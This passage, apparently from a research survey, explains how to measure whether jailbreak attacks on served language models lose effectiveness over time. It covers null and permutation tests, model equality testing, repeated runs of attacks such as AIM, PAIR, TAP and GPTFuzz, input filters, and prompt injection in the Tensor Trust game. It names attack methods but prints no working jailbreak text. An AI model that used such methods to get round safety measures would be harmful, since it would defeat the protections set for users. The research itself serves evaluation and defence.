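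For models that reason before answering, the amount of reasoning is another setting to hold constant. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked the same as after training on correct advice alone, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Testing with only one reasoning setting could therefore miss a change. Testing both isn't always possible, because GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off. It also accepts no custom temperature, so comparing two tests of it means assuming that the provider's default stayed the same.

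The second step is to collect several responses to each probe, because a served model can answer the same prompt differently within minutes. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated identical prompts at temperature 0, which should make the output as predictable as possible. GPT-4o-mini still gave about seven different answers per 30 runs (24%). At temperature 0.7, nearly every answer was different. The study comes from one author at a software company and its descriptions of the models are inconsistent, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Even so, a change in wording is not evidence that the model has changed.

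When Chishti and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, a database function it wrote passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They took this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so the next-day failure could easily have been the same run-to-run variation.

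The third step, the *null test*, measures this ordinary randomness. The researcher collects two batches of responses from the same model on the same day and compares them as if they came from different dates. For $m$ probes, let $r_i(a)$ be the share of responses to probe $i$ in batch $a$ that are refusals. One simple measure of the difference between batches $a$ and $b$ is

$$D(a,b) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| r_i(a) - r_i(b) \right|$$

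The absolute values matter because a model can become stricter about some requests and more lenient about others, and those changes would cancel out in a plain average. Kaplan found something similar in a preliminary test, where behaviour shifted clearly on two of seven alignment dimensions but the overall score did not change.

$D$ is above zero even when the model hasn't changed. If a model refuses each borderline probe half the time and each batch has ten responses per probe, $D$ averages about 0.18 between two batches. A researcher who skipped the null test might report that refusal rates had moved by 18 percentage points. With 100 responses per probe, the average $D$ falls to about 0.06.

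Much of the earlier work on drift had no null test. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and widely cited study, came close to including one. It found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. Kaplan points out that the study also reported how often one version disagreed with itself when asked again, which was 2.8% in one case and 7.0% in another. Similar randomness on the prime-number task couldn't explain a drop of 33 points.

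The fourth step is to send the same probes on a later date and calculate $D$ between the two dates. A *permutation test* then estimates the chance of getting a $D$ at least that large if the model had not changed. For each probe, the researcher pools the responses from both dates, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates $D$. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled values at least as large as the real one. Researchers usually suspect a change when the p-value is below 0.05.

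The null test is still necessary because the permutation test treats all responses from one date as interchangeable. They may not be if, for example, the provider routes requests differently at busy hours. If the permutation test finds a difference between two batches from the same day, something other than the date is causing it, and a later difference has to be larger to suggest that the model has changed. Collecting the two batches several hours apart makes such problems easier to notice.

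Frequent testing also produces false alarms. At a significance threshold of 0.05, weekly tests of a model that never changes have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year ($1 - 0.95^{52}$). A stricter threshold reduces this risk, as does repeating any positive test on fresh responses before accepting the result.

When the test finds no change, the researcher should work out how large a change it could have missed. If none of 300 independent responses to direct requests is harmful, the true rate could still be about 1%, since the upper 95% limit is roughly $3/n$. Several responses to one request are not independent evidence about other requests, so the real limit is higher. Kaplan accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when estimating uncertainty. In Kaplan's tests, most of the noise came from the model and not from the AI judge, so adding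 questions was more useful than improving the judge. That result comes from two small open-weight models, though, and may not hold for a served frontier model behind a filter.

### Tests that compare the text itself

*Model equality testing* checks whether two sets of responses could have come from the same distribution, which uses more of each response than counting refusals does. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare samples from a reference with samples from the API under test, using the same prompts and settings. The reference can be the original weights of an open model, or responses saved from the same API on an earlier date. For closed models, only saved responses are available, so the researcher has to start saving them before the model changes.

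Their best test compares pairs of responses to the same prompt and counts the positions at which the two have the same token (a word or piece of a word) or character. Call this count $k$. If $P$ is the reference and $Q$ the API, the distance between them is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k]$$

The first two terms measure how alike responses are within each set, and the third measures how alike they are between the sets. If the model is unchanged, the terms cancel and the expected distance is zero. A permutation test like the one above converts the measured distance into a p-value.

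Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered on purpose. With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it would miss a typical alteration about a quarter of the time. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so most evaluators can afford to run one.

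Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, then ran the test on its continuations of Wikipedia passages. After a single pass through 1,000 training examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. If a provider retrains a whole model to resist a jailbreak, the change may therefore be detectable in the model's answers to unrelated questions.

But the test detects any kind of change, including many that don't affect jailbreaks. On a coding benchmark, the measured distance was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.39$). A positive result is therefore a reason to re-run the baseline attacks, but it doesn't show how much their ASR has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models*, which used the same test, warns that a negative result does not certify an endpoint as faithful, because the test covers only the responses in the sample.

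Changes that affect only some requests are especially easy to miss. If a provider sends a random share $\varepsilon$ of requests to another model, the distance above is $\varepsilon^2$ times what a complete swap would produce. A routing error that affects 16% of requests would therefore produce less than 3% of the distance of a complete swap. Abraham and Bucknall also cite a paper by Cai and colleagues (2025) on auditing this kind of model substitution.

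Collecting hundreds of responses every day to monitor a model can become expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that reduces the cost by using more sensitive prompts. B3IT first searches for "border inputs", on which a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the distribution of outputs. It then sends these inputs regularly and compares the outputs over time. In tests on deliberately altered models, B3IT performed about as well as methods that need more access to the model, and it cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the output text. Because it needs only the output text, B3IT is useful for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which does not return *log probabilities*, the model's scores for possible next tokens.

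The sensitivity of border inputs is also a drawback, because a harmless change in the serving software might trigger the same alert as new safety training. B3IT is therefore better suited to deciding when to run a fuller set of probes than whether a jailbreak result is out of date.

### Filters that ordinary probes miss

A provider can add a filter that recognises one jailbreak and doesn't affect any other prompt. None of these methods would detect it, because Wikipedia passages, border inputs and direct requests would get the same responses as before, however many samples the researcher took.

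Across the GPT-3.5 snapshots that Shen and colleagues tested, most jailbreak prompts stopped working, but direct requests succeeded as often as before. A researcher who monitored only the direct requests would have concluded that nothing relevant had changed.

The probe set therefore needs some stored prompts from each baseline attack. It can also include the same attack wording around a harmless question, such as the simple sum that the November snapshot refused, which avoids disputes about whether the answer was harmful. A few reworded versions also help, since a narrow filter may block only the published text. The researcher should save error messages as well as replies, because a filter may stop a request before the model produces anything.

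Repeated probing with attack prompts may affect the result, because the provider receives every prompt and could use them to improve its filters or restrict the account that sends them. Including only a few attack prompts in the probe set and holding back some of the stored prompts for the final comparison reduces this risk but does not remove it.

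## Running older attacks again at different dates

Probes can show that a served model has changed, but not how much the change has weakened a particular jailbreak. To measure that, researchers have to rerun the jailbreak on several dates and keep everything else the same. In the most detailed published example, researchers tracked 12 attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for seven months in 2024. Early in that period, OpenAI moved the GPT-3.5 alias to a newer snapshot, and several of the attacks largely stopped working.

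### Setting up a repeated test

A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the list of harmful requests before the first test, and don't add or remove any later.
2. Archive the attack code, its settings and its attempt budget, along with every prompt the attack produces in the first test.
3. Choose the test dates in advance (every two weeks, say), and add one whenever the provider announces a new snapshot.
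4. On each date, send the direct requests and the stored attack prompts to both the served model and a frozen control, in shuffled order.
5. Re-optimise any attack that has a search procedure on the first and last dates, and after any large change, with the same attempt budget each time.
6. Save every response, then have one fixed version of the judge grade the responses from all dates together.

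Two results for AIM, the role-play prompt, show why the requests have to stay the same. Chen and colleagues used AIM to get the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to answer 31% of their questions. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 62% for GPT-4, very probably on the same snapshot. With no attack, GPT-4 answered 38% of the questions in *JailbreakRadar*, compared with 5% of Chen and colleagues', so the later list was much easier and AIM is unlikely to have become twice as effective.

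Every round of testing should also include direct requests, which contain no attack, because unsafe responses to attacks can become less common when models simply refuse more of the underlying requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of direct requests and 18.65% of requests with an attack. Suppose that a year later the rate with an attack had fallen to 14%. If the rate for direct requests was still 11%, the attacks would add only 3 points, less than half of what they added before. If it had dropped to 6%, the attacks would add 8 points, and the whole decline would come from models refusing more direct requests.

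A frozen control is useful only if the attack works on it. In Chu and colleagues' main tests, AIM succeeded 99% of the time on Vicuna, a small open-weight model, but never on Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. An ASR of 0% can't fall, so researchers couldn't use either Llama model to detect a fault that weakened AIM. A control is easier to find for PAIR, an automated search in which one model rewrites prompts for another. PAIR's ASR was between 41% and 76% on all five open-weight models that Chu and colleagues ran themselves.

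PAIR also shows why the attack's own tools need to stay fixed. Many automated attacks use a second model, often a commercial one, to write prompts or score replies. If the provider updates that model, the attack may get weaker while the target stays the same. Using an open-weight helper model avoids this problem. If that isn't possible, a simultaneous drop in the attack's success rate on the frozen control would at least reveal that the attack had weakened.

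Step 5 is expensive, but replaying stored prompts can badly underrate an attack that adapts to its target. Chu and colleagues measured this between models, though not between dates. PAIR prompts generated against Vicuna succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-4, hardly more than direct requests. When PAIR searched against GPT-4, it succeeded 80% of the time. The choice made almost no difference for LAA, a search that starts from a hand-written template, which succeeded on GPT-3.5 99% of the time with replayed prompts and 100% with a fresh search.

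Some movement between dates is chance, so the null test is needed here too. The researcher repeats the whole test on one day and counts how many requests switch between success and failure. If a share $q$ of $n$ requests switch at random, equally often in each direction, then 95% of the chance differences in ASR between two runs fall within about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}$$

If a fifth of 160 requests switch between success and failure from one test date to the other, the margin of error on the change in success rate is 7 percentage points either way. With 50 requests and the same share switching, it is 12 points, so a short list is suitable only for finding large drops.

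### JailbreakRadar's seven months of tests

Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 questions, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. For an appendix, they retested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from 19 January to 30 August 2024. On each of the 17 test dates, they ran the direct requests and the 12 attacks that need no access to a model's internals. The study's standard set-up used a temperature of 0.01 and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, whose verdicts matched those of human annotators on about 95% of a sample of 640 responses.

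On 16 February, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-3.5-turbo from the June 2023 snapshot, 0613, to the January 2024 snapshot, 0125. The alias gpt-4 pointed to its own June 2023 snapshot throughout.

On GPT-3.5, every attack except PAIR succeeded less often from 16 February. The update largely stopped the three hand-written prompts, including AIM, and most of the obfuscation attacks, which disguise a request, for example by encoding or translating it. PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz (which automatically varies existing jailbreak prompts) stayed fairly stable. On GPT-4, Chu and colleagues saw only minor declines, in one hand-written prompt and one obfuscation attack.

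The drop in GPT-3.5's results is more convincing because GPT-4's results hardly changed. A fault in the judge or the attack code should have affected both models. GPT-4 was therefore a rough control, though OpenAI could still have changed the system around the snapshot.

The evidence for smaller changes is much weaker. Chu and colleagues suspect that minor updates caused the fluctuations they saw on GPT-3.5 after the switch and the small declines on GPT-4. But they do not report how much the ASRs varied between runs on the same day, and a change of a few points on 160 questions could easily be chance. The judge was also a hosted model with an undated name, so its grading may have shifted slightly during the seven months. Only two of the 17 test dates came before the switch, so there is little evidence of how stable GPT-3.5 was until then.

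Chu and colleagues also do not say whether the automated attacks ran a new search on each date. If they did, that would partly explain their stability, since PAIR could adapt to the new snapshot and AIM couldn't.

### What a new attack would have gained from the switch

Two teams might each compare a new jailbreak with older ones on "gpt-3.5-turbo", one in January 2024 and the other in March. If both new jailbreaks have an ASR of 85%, the comparison each team reports depends heavily on which baseline attack it chooses.

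The table's baseline rates come from Chu and colleagues' main results for GPT-3.5. Those results have no test date, but AIM's rate is 99%, which makes sense only for the snapshot in use before 16 February. The appendix describes the later changes in words and a chart, so the last column shows the direction of each change without exact figures.

| Baseline attack | ASR on GPT-3.5 | New attack's result in January | Likely result in March |
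|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (hand-written) | 99% | 14 points behind | Far ahead |
| Devmode v2 (hand-written) | 53% | 32 points ahead | Much further ahead |
| GPTFuzz (automated) | 85% | Level | Level or slightly ahead |
| TAP (automated) | 81% | 4 points ahead | Slightly further ahead |
| PAIR (automated) | 62% | 23 points ahead | About the same |

With AIM as the baseline, the January team would have reported a failure and the March team a large advance, even though their attacks were equally effective. With PAIR as the baseline, both teams would have reported about the same lead. A comparison that uses only hand-written baselines is therefore especially sensitive to its date, and adding an automated search such as PAIR or TAP makes the problem easier to spot. PAIR is not a stronger attack than AIM in general, since it was much weaker on the June 2023 snapshot.

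Copying baselines would have caused the opposite error. *JailbreakRadar* appeared at a conference in July 2025 and lists its target only as gpt-3.5-turbo. A team that copied AIM's 99% from it would have compared its own attack with a rate that was already at least 17 months out of date.

### Comparing versions of the same model

Researchers can also measure the effect of updates by running the same attacks on several dated snapshots while the provider still offers them. This can't detect changes within a snapshot, but it is much faster than waiting for the provider to update the model.

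In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested the AIM jailbreak on the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, sent each one with and without the jailbreak, and labelled the responses by hand.

| Model and version | Direct requests answered | Answered with AIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 5% | 31% |
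| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 8% | 96% |

A new attack with an ASR of 80% on GPT-4 would have led AIM by 2 points on the March version and by 49 on the June version. With the same ASR on GPT-3.5, it would have trailed AIM on both versions. The same company updated both models over the same three months, yet AIM's ASR fell much more on GPT-4, so a correction measured on one model may be badly wrong for another.

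GPT-4 became stricter about both plain questions and AIM prompts, while GPT-3.5 became slightly more willing to answer plain questions and slightly less willing to answer them when AIM was used. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4. They tested only one jailbreak, so their results can't show whether the June version resisted others equally well.

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested more versions with three automated attacks, GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP. The 2023 preprint of the same title, which the team later extended to newer models, lists the refusal rates for each version. The ASRs below are 100% minus those rates.

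| Snapshot | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 (0613) | 85.6% | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 (1106) | 43.8% | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 (0125) | 75.0% | 76.9% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 79.4% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 66.2% | 45.0% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 46.3% | 31.9% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 86.3% | 36.6% | 28.1% |
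| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 78.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 54.4% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 45.0% | 77.5% | 65.0% |

Only GPT-4o became steadily harder to jailbreak. GPT-3.5 was most resistant in its November 2023 version, and the next version lost most of that resistance. On GPT-4, GPTFuzz's attack success rate rose from 46% on the January 2024 snapshot to 86% on the April one. A new attack with a success rate of 80% would therefore have beaten GPTFuzz on the January snapshot but not on the April one.

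The alias gpt-3.5-turbo moved directly from the June snapshot to the January one, skipping November's. A researcher using the alias would therefore have missed the temporary drop. Someone who had pinned the November snapshot might have mistaken the drop for a lasting fix. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI announced new systems for enforcing its usage policies around that time. They also found that the November version often ignored the required answer format in ordinary classification tasks, so some of its resistance may have come from following instructions less well.

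For GPT-3.5, the figures agree with the repeated tests in *JailbreakRadar*. Between the June and January snapshots, GPTFuzz lost about 11 points, TAP stayed level and PAIR gained 2. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the two studies share three authors and a list of questions.

For GPT-4, the two studies report rates that differ by at least 30 points for all three attacks, even though both apparently used the June 2023 snapshot. Chu and colleagues report 41% for GPTFuzz, 80% for PAIR and 71% for TAP, while the table gives 79%, 50% and 38%. Their rate is lower for GPTFuzz but higher for the other two. A researcher who used one study as the "before" and the other as the "after" would have found large changes in a model that, as far as anyone has documented, hadn't changed. Results from separate studies shouldn't go on one timeline, even if the model identifier, the attacks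 and the questions match.

Liu and colleagues' version of the direct request is also hard to interpret. They report how often each model refused "clean" queries, which no attack had optimised. The November version of GPT-3.5 refused all of them, while the June version answered 29%. But the queries may have contained a basic jailbreak prompt, since Liu and colleagues elsewhere treat high refusal rates on clean queries as evidence of protection against jailbreaks found in the wild.

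Among the open-weight models in the study, a newer version can be harder to break with one attack and easier with another. Between the small chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, PAIR's ASR fell from 57% to 41% and TAP's from 44% to 32%, but GPTFuzz's rose from 24% to 32%. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the newest version was the most resistant at the smallest of three sizes but not at the two larger ones. Developers can't patch an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded, so these differences come from the versions themselves, not from silent updates.

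The study also includes weekly tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, starting in late January 2024. Liu and colleagues didn't have time to run every attack each week, so they tested only misclassification, in which altered inputs make a model label text wrongly. The weekly tests therefore don't provide a second series of dated jailbreak results. GPT-3.5's accuracy shifted noticeably between 12 and 19 February, the week the alias moved. The paper prints the year of those dates as 2023, but the weekly tests began in 2024 and the paper dates the alias change to 16 February 2024.

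The weekly tests therefore detected the switch without using any jailbreaks. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on about 20,000 safety examples. The model then resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on three classification tasks, so a change in performance on harmless tasks can be a sign that it is time to re-run the attacks.

### Few repeated tests since 2024

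Few jailbreak tests seem to have been repeated on several dates in 2025 and 2026. *JailbreakRadar* came out in 2025, but its repeated tests ended in August 2024.

Most newer studies compare several models on one occasion. *JailMeter* ran 11 attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models and used direct requests for comparison. Wei, Shang and Bai (2026), in *Evolving Security in LLMs*, ran four attacks on ten models and found that newer versions were not consistently safer. GPTFuzz, for example, had an ASR of 16% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 89% on the similarly sized Llama 3.1. These studies can show whether a baseline is easier or harder to beat on a newer version, but not whether a version has changed since its release while keeping the same name.

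He and Li ran their main tests in May 2026, and their post-disclosure follow-up comes closer to a repeated test. On the newer model, the four older attacks scored 0% on one benchmark, and the new attack did substantially worse than before. Because the older attacks all scored zero, the new attack's lead equals its own ASR, and the follow-up can't show which older attack was the strongest competitor. The follow-up also changed the model and the date together, so it can't separate the effect of the disclosure from everything else that distinguishes the newer model.

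More regular testing may become easier. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes plans to offer the benchmark as a service that can repeat the same evaluation. If the requests and attacks stay the same between rounds, the results could form the kind of dated series that is now missing.

### Retired snapshots, cost and account restrictions

Once a provider retires a snapshot, outside researchers can no longer test it through that provider. Another cloud host may still offer it, but with its own filters. A frozen control can't replace responses that a researcher didn't save from the old snapshot, because it is a different model. It is safest to compare two snapshots while both are available, running all the attacks on both on the same day.

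Running time limits how often researchers can repeat the searches. Chu and colleagues timed five automated attacks over their 160 questions, which took about 26 hours in total on GPT-3.5 and 40 hours on GPT-4. They warn that these timings are rough because they depend on API traffic. Running all five searches on both models on 17 dates would take about 47 days if they ran one after another. Adding dates is even harder for studies that compare many models. Wei, Shang and Bai made 192 experimental runs, with 500 samples per attack, and each additional date would add the same amount of work.

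Replaying stored prompts takes far fewer queries than searching for new ones. For 12 attacks with one stored prompt per question, plus the direct requests, a test on one model needs 2,080 queries. A single search attack that rewrites each prompt up to 50 times can need 8,000 rewrites. A sensible compromise is to replay every two weeks and search again only when the replays or the change-detection probes suggest that something has changed. The searches on the first and last dates should still be run even if nothing seems to have changed, because a replay can't show whether an adaptive attack has become harder to run.

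Providers may also object to the test itself. OpenAI warned Chu and colleagues that it prohibits any content related to child sexual abuse or endangerment, whatever the purpose, and that it logs and reports such submissions. Chu and colleagues removed the category from their study. Older request lists may still contain such content, and they found two examples in a random sample of 100 requests from AdvBench. Researchers should screen an old list before sending any of it. If they have to drop a request partway through a series, they should also drop it from the results for earlier dates, so that every ASR covers the same requests.

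Even with a screened list, thousands of harmful requests from one account may look like abuse. Losing the account halfway through could end the series, so it is worth asking the provider for permission before the first test. If the tests have to move to another account, the researcher should record the date and repeat the null test, because providers may apply different limits or filters to different customers.

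Failed connections should be logged separately from refusals. If a script records every missing answer as a refusal, an overloaded server will look like a successful patch. Chu and colleagues left DeepSeek-V3 out of their timings because heavy use and outside attacks had made its API extremely unstable.

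## Telling a targeted fix from other reasons an old attack fails

Repeated tests can show that an old jailbreak stopped working, and roughly when, but not why. The developer may have made a targeted fix or hardened the model more generally. Or the stored prompts may work less well on the new model because they were written or optimised for a different one. This is called *poor transfer*, and it can occur even if the developer has never heard of the attack.

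The reason an old attack fails affects what a new attack's lead over it means. If the model has been hardened in general, both attacks face the same tougher model, so the lead is a fair result. A targeted fix puts only the old attack at a disadvantage. If the old attack transfers poorly to the current model, the researchers created the disadvantage by tuning the new attack to that model while reusing the old one unchanged.

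### What each explanation predicts

| Test on the newer model | Targeted fix | General hardening | Poor transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the stored prompts | Large drop | Drop | Large drop |
| Re-optimisation | Recovers, if the search can get away from the blocked pattern | Stays lower | Recovers |
| Close variants of the stored prompts | Drop less, the further they are from the blocked wording | Drop about as much as the originals | About as low as the originals |
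| Direct requests | No change | Drop, unless already near zero | No change |

Replay can't separate the three explanations, and a targeted fix looks much like poor transfer in most of the other rows. Asking a harmless question inside the attack's wording, as described earlier, is one extra check that can help tell those two apart. A fix that blocks the wording may block this question too, but under poor transfer the model should answer it.

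It also helps to record how the attack fails. A blocked prompt usually produces a refusal or an error message, while a prompt badly suited to the model often produces a harmless or off-topic answer. Finally, the researcher can replay the prompts on other models, including models older than the attack. If the prompts fail there too, the failure on the new model may not be due to a fix.

Several causes can operate at once. Suppose an attack had an ASR of 60% on the old model, and on the new model its stored prompts get 5% and a fresh search gets 40%. The fresh search recovers 35 of the 55 lost points, so a targeted fix or poor transfer probably accounts for those. The other 20 points suggest general hardening, although a targeted fix broad enough to block most of what the search produces would produce the same result.

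### Replayed attacks can fail without any fix

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) contains the best measurements of poor jailbreak transfer between model versions. It covers four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, dating from 2024 to 2026. Mitra ran an evolutionary search for jailbreaks against each generation, starting from the 400 requests in the public HarmBench list. The search kept the best prompt for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran it three times per generation with different random seeds, then replayed each collection of prompts on the other three generations.

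| Generation | ASR of attacks evolved against it | ASR of direct requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7 billion parameters) | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 12.3% | 4.6% |

When Mitra replayed the attacks on a different generation, the ASR was only 1.4% to 7.9%. Newer attacks failed on older models as well as the reverse. On Gemma 1, attacks evolved against later generations succeeded 4.7% to 7.9% of the time. Google can't have patched Gemma 1 against them, because its weights were already public and fixed when Mitra generated the prompts. If Mitra had only replayed older attacks on newer models, the low ASR would have looked like good evidence that Google had fixed the attacks. A large drop on replay is therefore evidence of a fix only if it is clearly bigger than the drop in the other direction.

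Part of the drop comes from selection. Each search tried about 10,000 prompts on its own target and kept at most 288, and each of those got a single try on another model generation. The stored prompts of any search attack have this advantage on the model they were selected on, whatever the next model's defences.

The replayed prompts succeeded less often than direct requests on both Gemma 3 (4.5% to 6.7%, compared with 11.3%) and Gemma 4. This comparison is rough because the collections and the request list contain different proportions of each type of harm. Many of the prompts also use encodings that a small model may not be able to decode.

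How well the old attacks seem to transfer depends heavily on how Mitra defined success. The first version of the paper counted every response that was not a refusal. By that measure, 49% to 52% of the replayed attacks worked on Gemma 1, not far below the 59.4% for attacks evolved against it, so there was little sign of poor transfer. The November 2026 version also requires the response to be harmful. Gemma 1 was therefore answering about half of the replayed prompts, mostly with nothing harmful, which looks more like poor transfer than blocking. Gemma 4 refused more than 80% of the replayed prompts. It was also the generation that most often refused attacks evolved against it, so some general hardening probably contributed in addition to poor transfer.

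The exact rates are uncertain because the judge was a small Llama model (8 billion parameters). A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rechecked 46 responses the small one had labelled harmful and agreed on 34 (74%). Over the full sample of 52 responses, the two judges agreed only slightly more than expected by chance ($\kappa = 0.15$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The search also favoured prompts that scored well with the small judge, so it may have selected for some of that judge's mistakes. Cutting the rates for attacks on their own generation by a quarter to allow for such mistakes would still leave all four above the highest replay rate.

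Three seeds per generation are too few to conclude firmly which generation is safest. Even if every seed for one generation scored better than every seed for another, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.10. Mitra does not claim statistical significance.

Prompts can transfer badly between developers too. Chu and colleagues optimised GCG prompts on Vicuna and replayed them on eight other models. The average ASR was 35%, compared with 40% for direct requests to the same models.

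*REPRO* (2026), which introduces another automated attack, provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that jailbreaks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 "with minimal adaptation", but does not give a measured rate. Adapting a prompt is partway between replaying it and re-optimising it, so this observation is compatible with the Gemma results.

### When the attack does worse than a plain question

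Poor transfer is a less convincing explanation for a failed attack when the model answers questions asked directly but refuses them inside a readable jailbreak. In *JailbreakRadar*, Llama 3 answered 39% of direct requests but none of the same requests inside AIM, a well-known role-play prompt. AIM's ASR fell from 13% on Llama 2 to 0% on Llama 3, while the rate for direct requests rose from 31% to 39%. This change suggests a targeted fix even more strongly, because general hardening should have lowered both rates.

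Chu and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained the Llama models to reject prompts with certain openings, such as AIM's, regardless of the question being asked. They note that encoded prompts can also score below direct requests because some models can't decode them, but this doesn't explain AIM's score, since AIM is in plain English. The two other hand-written prompts they tested scored 2% and 0% on Llama 3. Meta may therefore have trained the model against a whole style of prompt, which would be a broader fix than one for AIM alone but still not general hardening.

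The 39% comes mostly from mild requests. Six of the 16 categories, including political campaigning, impersonation and unauthorised professional advice, supplied nearly nine-tenths of Llama 3's answers to direct requests. In seven other categories, including malware and terrorism, it answered none. The AIM result therefore shows that the wording made Llama 3 less likely to answer mild questions, but it can't show the same for the most harmful ones, because Llama 3 already answered none of those when asked directly.

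A developer could produce a similar pattern without retraining the model. Chu and colleagues put Prompt-Guard, a small input filter from Meta, in front of their nine models. The table shows each attack's average ASR across the models it could run on.

| Attack | Starts from a known jailbreak prompt? | No filter | With Prompt-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | It is one | 62% | 0% |
| LAA | Yes | 87% | 0% |
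| AutoDAN | Yes | 70% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | Yes | 58% | 1% |
| PAIR | No | 64% | 56% |
| TAP | No | 65% | 59% |

LAA was the strongest attack in the study until the researchers added the filter, which made it useless. If a provider deployed such a filter between two tests, a new attack could overtake LAA without improving on it in any other way. The ranking of the old attacks would also change, with PAIR and TAP moving from the middle to the top. The experiment shows that one small filter would be enough to cause these changes, but it doesn't show that any provider has deployed one.

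More recent results on Anthropic's models are consistent with fixes of this kind. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the study of Opus 4.8 and the two Fable models described earlier, also tested h4rm3l, a set of fixed ways to disguise or reframe a request. On Opus 4.8, h4rm3l succeeded in 0.17% of attempts and TAP in 8.52%. These rates exaggerate the gap, because each of the 7,826 requests counted as six attempts for h4rm3l but only one for TAP, which runs a whole search per request. But even if all 80 of h4rm3l's successes had involved different requests, it would have succeeded on only 1.0% of the requests.

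Franco concludes that safety training has largely fixed these well-known weaknesses. That is plausible, but the study includes no older model on which the same templates worked, so its results can't show how much less effective the templates have become.

### A game with recorded fixes

Researchers could identify a targeted fix more easily if they knew exactly when each defence changed and could observe the same attack elsewhere at the same time. The online game Tensor Trust provides both. Each player writes instructions for a language model that guards a virtual bank account, and other players submit text to trick the model into granting access. These attacks are *prompt injections*, inputs that lead a model to set aside its instructions. Jailbreaks have a different purpose, so the size of a fix's effect may differ for them, but researchers could use the same method to study it.

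Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. They grouped near-copies of an attack into families and looked for cases in which a family had broken into an account and the owner then changed the defence. For each case they compared the family's success before and after the change, both against that account (the target, $T$) and against other players' accounts ($O$):

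$$\Delta = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (O_{\text{after}} - O_{\text{before}})$$

In 218 cases, the family attacked the target both before and after the change. Its success rate fell from 54% to 24% against the target and from 30% to 28% against other accounts, so it fell 28 points more against the target. The main estimate uses the 203 cases with enough attacks on other accounts in both periods, and gives more weight to the more precise cases. By that estimate, success fell 24.5 points more against the target than against other accounts, with a 95% interval from 13.3 to 36.2.

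Subtracting the change in success against other accounts removes the effect of causes the accounts share. If players had become worse at using the attack, or OpenAI had updated the model behind most of the accounts, success should have fallen against the other accounts too. The weakness also didn't seem to fade by itself, since the same attack family still succeeded 55% of the time when the defence wasn't changed after a break-in.

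The design isolates the effect of changing a defence well, but it is less good at showing that the owner aimed the change at that attack. After the change, the target was about as vulnerable as everyone else. If the attack had happened to suit the old wording, almost any rewrite might have had that effect, and the attack's failure would again be a case of poor transfer. There are signs of deliberate repair, however. Among cases in which the owner came back within a week, the owner changed the defence in 78% and tested the attack on their own account in 42%.

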